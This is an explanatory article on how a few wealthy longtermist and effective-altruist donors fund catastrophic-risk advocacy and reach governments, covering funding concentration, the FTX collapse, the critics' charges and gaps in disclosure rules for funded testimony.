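# Critiques of longtermist funding and influence over government catastrophic-risk agendas

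## Who funds catastrophic-risk advocacy and how it reaches governments

A small group of wealthy donors, most of them from the technology industry, has funded much of the advocacy for governments to prepare for pandemics, nuclear war, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and other extreme risks. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many also sympathise with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Critics argue that this funding gives the donors too much say over which dangers governments address first. Funders and advocates reply that governments had neglected these dangers and that philanthropists could act sooner.

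### Terms

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. Congress put a similar definition into law in December 2022. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change.

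An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential, though the American statute counts only extinction. The term is much narrower than "global catastrophe" because it excludes even a war from which humanity takes millennia to recover. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000.

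Longtermists care about existential risks because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. But many people who work on catastrophic risks are not longtermists. Arms-control negotiators and epidemiologists worked on them long before the term "longtermism" existed, and the case for government action does not depend on the far future. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) make that case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They use Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which at a constant rate is about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population under 9 billion, an average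 American's chance of dying in one within ten years is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or roughly 1%. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, and they conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations do not matter.

The inputs are guesses, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI figure the most speculative of them. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder discussed here, and the paper recommends that longtermists make cost-benefit analysis their goal in politics. An official who hears a cost-benefit argument therefore cannot infer much about the philosophy of the person making it, and still has to judge the argument by its numbers.

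### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give through Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff. Open Philanthropy researched causes and recommended grants for it. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy has directed about $7 billion since 2014, including large sums for global health, and the money came overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

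On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Its communications director wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the organisation had for most of its history worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and now advised many donors. The word "open" also no longer fit, because as the organisation grew, staff stopped publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. In an interview with Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, put the money from other donors at over $200 million in 2025. But when the name changed, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given mostly to global health. The new name is therefore poor evidence that catastrophic-risk groups have more donors than before.

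Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to finance longtermist projects. The fund had made 262 grants and investments by June, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, and ended that November, when FTX collapsed.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator, and software combines these inputs into proposed grants, which he can adjust. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve evaluators.

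Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge mainly advise donors. Longview runs a pooled fund for longtermist causes and received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund in 2022. Founders Pledge serves entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity, and runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

When grants involve advisers or pooled funds, it is necessary to distinguish the ultimate funder from an intermediary that passes the money on. In 2025, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $565,000 of Tallinn's money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with Founders Pledge as the charity that receives the payment. Somebody who looked only at the final transfer would mistake Founders Pledge for the donor.

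### Five routes into government

Grants to think tanks are the most familiar route. They pay researchers to write briefings, answer official consultations and meet civil servants who have little time to study remote dangers themselves. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $5.1 million for "general support", which lets the centre choose what to work on. Other grants are for specific projects. In January 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, received $2.5 million through Founders Pledge to launch "Averting Armageddon".

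Donors also fund fellowships that recruit and train specialists, some of whom go to work in legislators' offices or government departments. The best-known example is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress and federal agencies with Open Philanthropy's support. Open Philanthropy has funded fellowships outside AI too. It paid $286,000 for a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland under its biosecurity programme, and $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, for biosecurity fellowships, policy work and running costs. Tuna names the "talent pipeline" into government, civil society and academia as one of three aims of Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety.

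In Britain, donors have paid for the secretariat of an all-party parliamentary group (APPG). APPGs are informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest. Parliament gives them no staff, so outside bodies often provide it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded, helped set up the APPG for Future Generations and undertook to provide its secretariat in order, it said, to "directly challenge political short-termism". The Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank, later took over the secretariat. The sums were small. The APPG reported costs of £63,500 for the thirteen months to June 2021. By June 2022 it had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, a set of pooled charitable funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

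With that money, the secretariat ran briefings and evidence sessions, and the group grew to more than 100 members from both Houses. Founders Pledge, which recommended the group to donors, credits it with supporting the astronomer Lord Rees in his successful call for a House of Lords committee on risk planning. The secretariat says it is not a lobbyist and describes its work as non-partisan support for any parliamentarian who cares about the future.

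Advocacy organisations openly press for specific measures. Global Shield, which works on all catastrophic risks, started with $550,000 from six Founders Pledge members and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Global Shield — Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*, records a further $2.32 million over two years for work that would begin in the United States and Australia. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* describes a summit the group held in September 2024, where members of Congress, emergency-management officials and researchers from institutes such as RAND discussed how to carry out the 2022 catastrophic-risk law.

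Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, an appeal to donors, goes further and credits Global Shield with action in Congress that led to a federal assessment of existential risks. That credit looks generous, because Congress had already ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk in the 2022 law, nearly two years before the summit. Global Shield's own influence is more plausible in the claim that it worked with Congress to require a new review of the government's continuity plans, which keep agencies running in a disaster, though this claim also comes from a funder.

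Election spending is the most direct route, but American charities may not spend on elections, so donors use political action committees (PACs), other political groups and personal gifts. In 2022 a PAC that Bankman-Fried had set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former Oxford researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon on pandemic preparedness and economic growth. Flynn lost the Democratic primary. Some local voters distrusted him because of the money, and one called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Bankman-Fried's PAC spent $24 million in six months on candidates who supported pandemic prevention, and then appeared to stop. By 2026 the focus had shifted to AI and the donors were more varied. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) counted $48 million from AI safety groups and individuals, some of them researchers in the field.

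### Influence, selection and agenda-setting

People arguing about these routes often conflate distinct things that a hypothetical case can separate. Suppose a foundation believes engineered pandemics are the gravest threat to the country. It gives a grant to a think tank, whose director then briefs a minister on that threat.

Donor influence is a change in what a grantee says or does because of who pays. It would occur if a director meant to talk to a minister about flooding but switched to engineered pandemics to please the foundation that funds her. Donor selection is a donor's choice to fund people who already agree with it, which changes whose views are heard without changing anyone's view. It would occur if the director had worried about engineered pandemics for fifteen years and would have told any minister the same, and the foundation picked her over a colleague who worries about floods.

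The minister hears the same briefing whether the foundation influences the director or selects one who already agrees with it, but the remedies differ. A contract that guarantees the director's freedom to publish protects her against influence. It doesn't address selection, because she already freely says what the foundation believes. In that case, only a second funder willing to pay the flood expert would change what the minister hears.

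The British parliamentary group's secretariat makes the same distinction in its own defence. The disclaimer in the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat* states that the parliamentary members and the secretariat set the agenda and then "seek funding from sources who are keen to support that agenda". If that is accurate, it answers the charge that funders influence the agenda, but it also fairly describes, from the grantee's side, how funders select groups whose agenda they already support.

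The line between selecting projects and changing grantees' views can blur in practice. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, told MIT Technology Review that a few funders with a particular ideology select, "consciously or unconsciously", for ideas they like, and that people have to speak the funders' language to advance. If researchers learn that language in the hope of a grant, selection changes what they say even before a donor asks for anything. Some projects fit neither description because the funder helped create them. Founders Pledge staff helped design a forum at the US National Academy of Sciences on unofficial diplomacy between the great powers, then funded it with $429,000.

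The director's briefing can also influence government in two ways. If the minister had never thought about engineered pandemics and orders a review after the briefing, the director has set the agenda by helping to determine which problems officials attend to. If the minister was already drafting a law on synthetic DNA and the director convinces him to make customer screening compulsory, she has persuaded him on a particular policy. Agenda-setting leaves fewer traces, and it can succeed even if the minister rejects every proposal that follows. The 2022 law's requirement for a report on catastrophic risk every ten years is a form of agenda-setting, because officials must look at the problem whatever they decide to do about it.

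### The charges

Critics make eight main charges against the donors and the groups they fund:

- So much of the money comes from so few people that their judgements, and their mistakes, become the whole field's.
- Officials and the public often cannot tell whose money lies behind the advice they receive.
- Donors pay for staff who work inside government on the very subjects the donors care about.
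- Think tanks and researchers cannot assess a risk freely when their salaries depend on a funder who has already made up his mind.
- Some donors have had money in AI companies that stand to gain or lose from the policies their grantees discuss.
- Attention to speculative disasters has come at the expense of harms that people suffer now.
- Donors manufactured public alarm about AI that would not otherwise exist.
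- Nobody elected these donors, so they have no right to shape public priorities even where they are correct about the risks.

No single camp holds all eight. On the left, Farhad Ebrahimi, whose Chorus Foundation gives money to communities to spend on their own priorities, finds the whole approach "very 'benevolent dictator'". He objects to rich people deciding at all, which would apply to malaria nets as much as to AI. Critics on the right target regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign by Trump administration officials, including the defence secretary, against a movement they blame for AI "doom". *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, ties groups that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic, which builds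 AI.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, objects that the money goes towards a science-fiction scenario while people go hungry. Some academic critics are also insiders. Kemp is a longtermist himself by some definitions, and in 2021 he and his colleague Carla Zoe Cremer circulated a paper, "Democratizing Risk", which criticised the study of catastrophic risk for relying on one techno-utopian outlook and excluding more common moral views. He wants the field to draw on a wider range of ideas, which would not satisfy officials who want less AI regulation.

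## How concentrated the funding is

Funding concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest donor or donors. It matters because a field that depends on one donor is vulnerable to that donor's mistakes, changes of mind or bad luck. Estimates of the share vary because people disagree about which work to count as part of the field. In biosecurity, for example, donors tied to effective altruism supply about 4% of philanthropic money if the total covers all work on disease outbreaks, but more than 80% if it covers only work on the very worst ones.

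### Counting the AI money

Critics often cite totals from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and opposes what she calls "AI panic". In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's AI debate, she described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" and estimated that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on it since 2014, with most of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported that her estimate had passed $1 billion by November 2025.

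A map of AI existential-risk funding published in October 2026 totals $2.879 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $2.034 billion of that, or 71%, but the total leaves out a further $868 million. Coefficient's share of the combined $3.747 billion would be between 54%, if none of the missing money is Coefficient's, and 77%, if all of it is.

Her total also mixes grants already made, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving. Transfers can make a field look less concentrated than it is. Suppose Coefficient gives $10 million to a fund, which passes it on to a laboratory. A map that counts both payments shows $20 million, with only half attributed to Coefficient. Projections are guesses about future giving, and including them can raise or lower the share.

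Her figure for Coefficient is still believable. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put Open Philanthropy's grants in the field at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more for 2026. The total is about $1.85 billion. It matches her figure only loosely, because the last three amounts are described as covering technical research, security and field-building, with no mention of policy work.

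The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much bigger number. Its report claims that a network around Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and has pledges of $37.8 billion more. The blog Pixel Envy, in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the New York Post's story about the report deceptive. The $5.9 billion figure is hard to reconcile with AI spending alone, since so much of Coefficient's $7 billion to date is for global health.

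Open Philanthropy's own estimates imply a far lower share. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving published under its old name, put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an AI total of $450–750 million, so Open Philanthropy's $168 million would be 22–37% of it. The $168 million is probably too low, since it may leave out policy grants. But the gap between 22% and 71% is reason enough to ask what any quoted share includes.

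### The Herfindahl index

The largest donor's share does not reveal whether the rest of the money comes from one rival or from fifty. Economists who study markets use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when a single donor pays for everything, 0.5 when there are two equal donors, and 0.1 when there are ten. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

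Coefficient's 71% share of Weiss-Blatt's total puts the index between about 0.50, if the other 29% comes from many small donors, and 0.59, if it comes from one. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates what each funder gives, which allows a fuller calculation, though many of the amounts are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share |
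|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 5% | 63 | 4% |
| Total | 554 | | 1,793 | |
| Herfindahl index | 0.54 | | 0.37 | |

An index of 0.54 is equivalent to a field with fewer than two equal-sized donors. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated. If the forecasts for 2026 hold, the index will fall to 0.37, equivalent to about 2.7 equal-sized donors, even though Coefficient will more than double its giving.

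That fall depends heavily on Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The $350 million for Longview comes from doubling its first-half figure. Longview's row also combines money from several ultimate funders, and some money may appear in two rows because funders give to one another.

Campos and Schiff describe how a dominant donor shapes a field. Open Philanthropy funded training for young researchers, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, which let it "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Researchers who disagreed with those preferences could still work, but had few other funders to apply to.

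When funding is this concentrated, one donor's errors are hard to offset. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that a much smaller donor pool, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that work. People in the field still disagree about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some think it sped up the development of technology they fear. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

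### Biosecurity, nuclear policy and general risk

Outside AI, the concentration of funding varies much more. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a study done under contract to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimates that $130 billion a year goes to preventing and containing disease outbreaks worldwide. Governments provide up to $100 billion of it and philanthropists about $1 billion. The author spent at most 40 hours on the study and expects the figures to be right only within a factor of two or three.

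The largest private funders of biosecurity are the Wellcome Trust at about $370 million a year, the Gates Foundation at $330 million, the vaccine coalition CEPI at $180 million and the Novo Nordisk Foundation at $110 million. Open Philanthropy ranks between fourth and eighth. Those four contribute 0.29 to the Herfindahl index if the philanthropic total is $1 billion, and 0.11 if it is $1.6 billion, the top of the author's range. By either figure, biosecurity philanthropy as a whole is much less concentrated than AI safety.

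Effective altruist donors supply about 4% of biosecurity philanthropy, or roughly $40 million, which is 0.03% of all biosecurity spending. But in reply to a reader, the author agreed that these donors probably provide more than 80% of philanthropic funding specifically for global catastrophic biological risks, such as an engineered pandemic, though the author was not very confident in that figure.

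The 80% figure is more useful for judging who could close down the specialist groups that brief officials on extreme pandemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, three of the best-known American institutions in the field, all receive money from Open Philanthropy. The 4% figure is more useful for comparing those groups with everyone else who talks to a health ministry, including epidemiologists, vaccine makers and the minister's own staff.

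Public budgets are far larger than all of this. The American government spent about $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023, while Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants came to $30 million in 2024, about an eighth of 1% of that. The grants grew to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. If other donors' giving had stayed the same, Coefficient's 2026 grants would make up about 13% of biosecurity philanthropy.

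Grant pages rarely show how much a recipient depended on a donor's money. Open Philanthropy gave the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense $4.6 million for general support in 2025 and the Council on Strategic Risks more than $6.6 million over two grants. Calculating what share of each organisation's income came from these grants requires knowing its other income.

Open Philanthropy gave Global Shield $2.32 million, which is 81% of the money the group received from Open Philanthropy and through Founders Pledge combined. That is a rough estimate of the group's reliance on one funder, and any other gifts would lower the share. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so anyone who totals grants by category would count it as AI funding, not general-risk advocacy.

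Nuclear policy also had a dominant donor, the MacArthur Foundation, which is not longtermist. It was among the field's largest private funders for years, and in 2021 it announced that it would leave. Its grantees then had to look for replacements, much as a biosecurity group would if Coefficient left. In 2025 Longview helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy, so in this case longtermist money made a field less dependent on a single foundation. But Coefficient committed about 35 times that amount to AI in August 2026 alone.

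The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not correct the tilt towards AI either. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of its $34.33 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. The fund gives groups that work on nuclear war or supervolcanoes a second place to apply, but its priorities are not very different.

### When FTX disappeared

The FTX Future Fund briefly gave the field a second source of very large grants. At launch, its team planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By June they had committed about $132 million, and by September about $160 million. Moskovitz later wrote that it had "felt like plurality was happening".

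The team resigned on 10 November 2022. They warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its commitments and questioned the integrity of the business that had financed it. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Pandemic work lost funding. Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group run by Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel, had been pressing Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars on prevention. It lost its backer, and Gabriel stepped down. The family's foundation had promised ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, $5 million for reporting on pandemic preparedness and biological threats. ProPublica had received about a third of the money when the payments stopped, and it decided to return what it had received.

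Other grantees feared that they would have to return money they had already spent. In an American bankruptcy, the people winding up a company can sue to recover some of the payments it made before it failed, and distribute the money to its creditors. A charity can face such a claim, known as a clawback, even if it knew nothing of any fraud and has already spent the money on salaries. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

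Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money. It also paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much it could afford to give. Its own funds had shrunk too, because Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and shares in its parent company, Meta, lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022.

The critics were right about dependence, but FTX's arrival had made funding less concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl index. Grantees who built plans on FTX's money still ended up worse off than those who had stayed with the dominant donor. The index doesn't measure whether a new donor's money is sound, or whether two donors are likely to run short in the same year.

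### Good Ventures narrows its giving

A donor can cause trouble without collapsing. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few smaller causes and to stop expanding into new ones for the time being. The causes it left made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and it stayed in major areas such as AI safety and biosecurity. But Open Philanthropy's staff, who had wanted to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, had to look for another funder. Open Philanthropy called this heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks.

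Moskovitz's explanation was mainly about his limited time and energy, which each cause used up along with money, and his anxiety about possible retribution for his national political work. Any donor has limits like these, but when one donor pays for most of a field, that donor's limits also restrict what the field can study.

Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argued that Open Philanthropy had itself to blame. He had spent years on projects meant to bring in other donors, and he said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and had discouraged him from continuing. Another participant in the discussion doubted that its money would have helped, because Tallinn was already paying for grants through the fund and adding Open Philanthropy's money would have made him a less independent alternative. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost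 time. Along with Tallinn and others, he has since helped to finance Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Habryka announced in 2026.

Good Ventures partly reversed itself in October 2025. It became willing to fund work on digital minds and to consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre groups working on AI policy. The day after the reversal, Open Philanthropy wrote that some conservative groups might still not suit Good Ventures and would need other donors.

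### The funders' replies

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2025 that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. The usual defence of this concentration is that few others would fund the work. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* quotes a former senior American policymaker: "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded." According to Founders Pledge, governments spend billions on health security but very little of that on the most extreme pandemics.

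Founders Pledge was asking for donations when it published this, and one of its two outside reviewers worked at Open Philanthropy. Still, the claim fits the biosecurity estimates, in which private money for the extreme cases comes almost entirely from one community. The claim is a good explanation of how the concentration arose but a weaker defence of leaving it in place, particularly if Habryka is right that the main donor hindered alternatives.

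Funders also argue that a large donor can act quickly. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that guardrails for AI are a natural role for philanthropy because government will not move as fast. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

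Such speed is useful in an emergency like the one FTX grantees faced. It also leaves fewer people to catch a mistake, which matters more as grants get larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million were made in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

Coefficient has responded to the remaining worry by looking for more donors. By October 2025 it was advising over 20 people who gave significant sums to AI safety. It says it can usually offer them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Part of the reason is political, since a conservative group gains from having recognisably conservative donors, and a European group from having European ones. Many grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from elsewhere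 can free them to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures.

These arrangements protect a grantee against suddenly losing one donor, but they do less to help a group that Coefficient's staff would have turned down. When outside donors follow the staff's advice or give to earn a match, the same staff still choose where the money goes.

### New fortunes and the same advisers

In September, Berger said Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. About half was for charities that GiveWell recommends, after Coefficient committed $1 billion in July in what it described as a one-off surge. With the biosecurity grants and the more than $1 billion later forecast for AI, the year's total would be somewhat above $2 billion.

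Stock market listings of AI companies could lead to much larger sums than these. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent a tenth of it each year, they would add about $37 billion to annual giving, only part of which would go to catastrophic risks. Berger compared the $37 billion to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

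*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. The company says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. It is less clear whether that excludes grants to think tanks that brief officials. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes non-profits preparing to expand after the company went public in November. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, put the money at well over $100 billion and predicted that the newly rich employees would use it to take matters into their own hands.

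The pledged shares have not yet become grants, and their value rises and falls with the price of AI companies. Ransohoff estimates that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster, while a crash would reduce it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading laboratories lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI. If he is right, ten new donors could lower the Herfindahl index and still all run short at the same time, as FTX and Meta's shareholders did in 2022. Nuclear and biosecurity groups that rely on the same donors would also lose income, regardless of whether the risks they study had changed.

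Funding can be more concentrated when counted by adviser than by funder, because several donors may follow the same adviser. Suppose Good Ventures gives $1 billion to a field and twenty new donors give $50 million each. The index counted by ultimate funder is 0.5² + 20 × 0.025², or about 0.26. If all twenty follow Coefficient's recommendations, the index counted by adviser is 1. If ten follow them and ten choose for themselves, it is 0.57. Real donors fall between following every recommendation and choosing independently, because they can reject advice and often have interests of their own.

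In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advertisement from May 2026, Coefficient's recruiters wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, and that most of this money was waiting on a "tiny number" of grant and investment advisers. They said a new recruit could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One of the recruiters said the job often suits people straight out of university and gave four colleagues as examples. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

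New money can also go through Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but they are small. Coefficient employs 70 of the about 109 full-time staff who work on AI safety at the funders in the bulletin. That is 64% of the staff, while Coefficient is expected to give 56% of the money in 2026.

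## What funders and advocates disclose

Most of what outsiders know about catastrophic-risk funding comes from grants that donors chose to publish, so it is hard to accuse the largest donors of simple secrecy. Critics have a stronger case that officials who take advice from funded experts may never learn who paid for it.

### The parts of disclosure

Full disclosure of a grant covers five separate facts:

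- the ultimate funder
- the amount
- the purpose, which can be anything from general support to a campaign for one bill
- any intermediary that passes the money on
- whether the official who receives the advice is aware of any of this

Even when a funder lists the donor, amount, purpose and intermediary in a public database, a legislator can hear the resulting advice without knowing any of them. This happened when Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, appeared before a House subcommittee on 1 February 2023. In his written statement, *Challenges and Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics* (Inglesby, 2023), he urged Congress to strengthen the science of tracing outbreaks to their source and said that more federal money was probably necessary. He told members that his opinions were his own and not the university's, but he named no donor. He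 also praised a contest his colleagues had helped run, in which entrants tried to identify the laboratory behind an engineered piece of DNA, and called it "foundation funded" without naming the foundation.

Yet anyone could have looked up one of the centre's main donors. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records a three-year grant of $20,192,755 from September 2019, partly to build "communications and advocacy capacity". Its 2017 grant page, also titled *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, records $16 million. Good Ventures' *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* lists another $3.9 million for a doctoral programme, under a grant still running on the day of the hearing. The three grants total about $40 million.

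Inglesby broke no rule, and nothing in the statement suggests that the money changed his views. But members had another reason to want the information, because Open Philanthropy also funded the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. A legislator who heard the same advice from all three institutions might have counted three independent opinions, unaware that one donor had chosen to fund them all.

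Jassi Pannu, a scholar at the same centre, testified to the same subcommittee in December 2025. When introducing herself in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) mentioned her medical career and an earlier job at Google AI, but not the centre's donors. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had awarded the centre a further $10 million over three years.

### What American law requires

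The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule applies to witnesses who do not represent a government. They must disclose any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments from the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing, and whether they are a director, adviser or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in that subject (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025). The *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2025), the form used by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which heard Inglesby and Pannu, has no question about private American donors, so a witness could leave out even a $20 million grant from Good Ventures.

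The rule has gaps even for foreign money. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a review of forms from three House committees by the watchdog group POGO, concluded that the rule did not truly require think tanks to disclose every potential foreign conflict of interest. The rule also covers only hearings, and no general rule requires think-tank researchers to name their private American donors when they brief congressional aides informally.

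Tax returns contain more information, but what the public can see depends on who files.

| Who files | Names of its own donors | Grants it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Public | Public |
| Public charity, including most think tanks | Known to the tax authority, hidden from the public | Public if above $5,000 to an American organisation |
| Advocacy non-profit | Not reported to the tax authority since 2020 | Public if above $5,000 to an American organisation |
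| Private company owned by a donor | No charity return | No charity return |

Money is much easier to trace forwards from the donor than backwards from the adviser. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it has to name any think tank it pays on its tax return. The think tank's public return may show a $5 million gift without naming the donor. An official checking on an adviser starts with the think tank, whose return is the less informative of the two.

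Donations made through intermediaries are harder to trace. Many rich people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity's tax return lists the think tank that received a grant but not the donor who recommended it. Returns also arrive late. A foundation that makes a grant in January can, with an extension, report it as late as November of the following year. By then Congress may have passed the bill that the grant was meant to influence.

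### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do and how much they are paid. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, an organisation or an individual abroad.

On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. It had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington, and was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's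 AI Safety Institute. Cruz called its American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office, and asked for the Justice Department's records on GovAI by 12 December. The committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, described the letter as a request for an investigation.

GovAI replied that it would cooperate with the authorities if required. Its spokesperson called it "a strictly independent organisation", according to a Reuters report published in Business Day as *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

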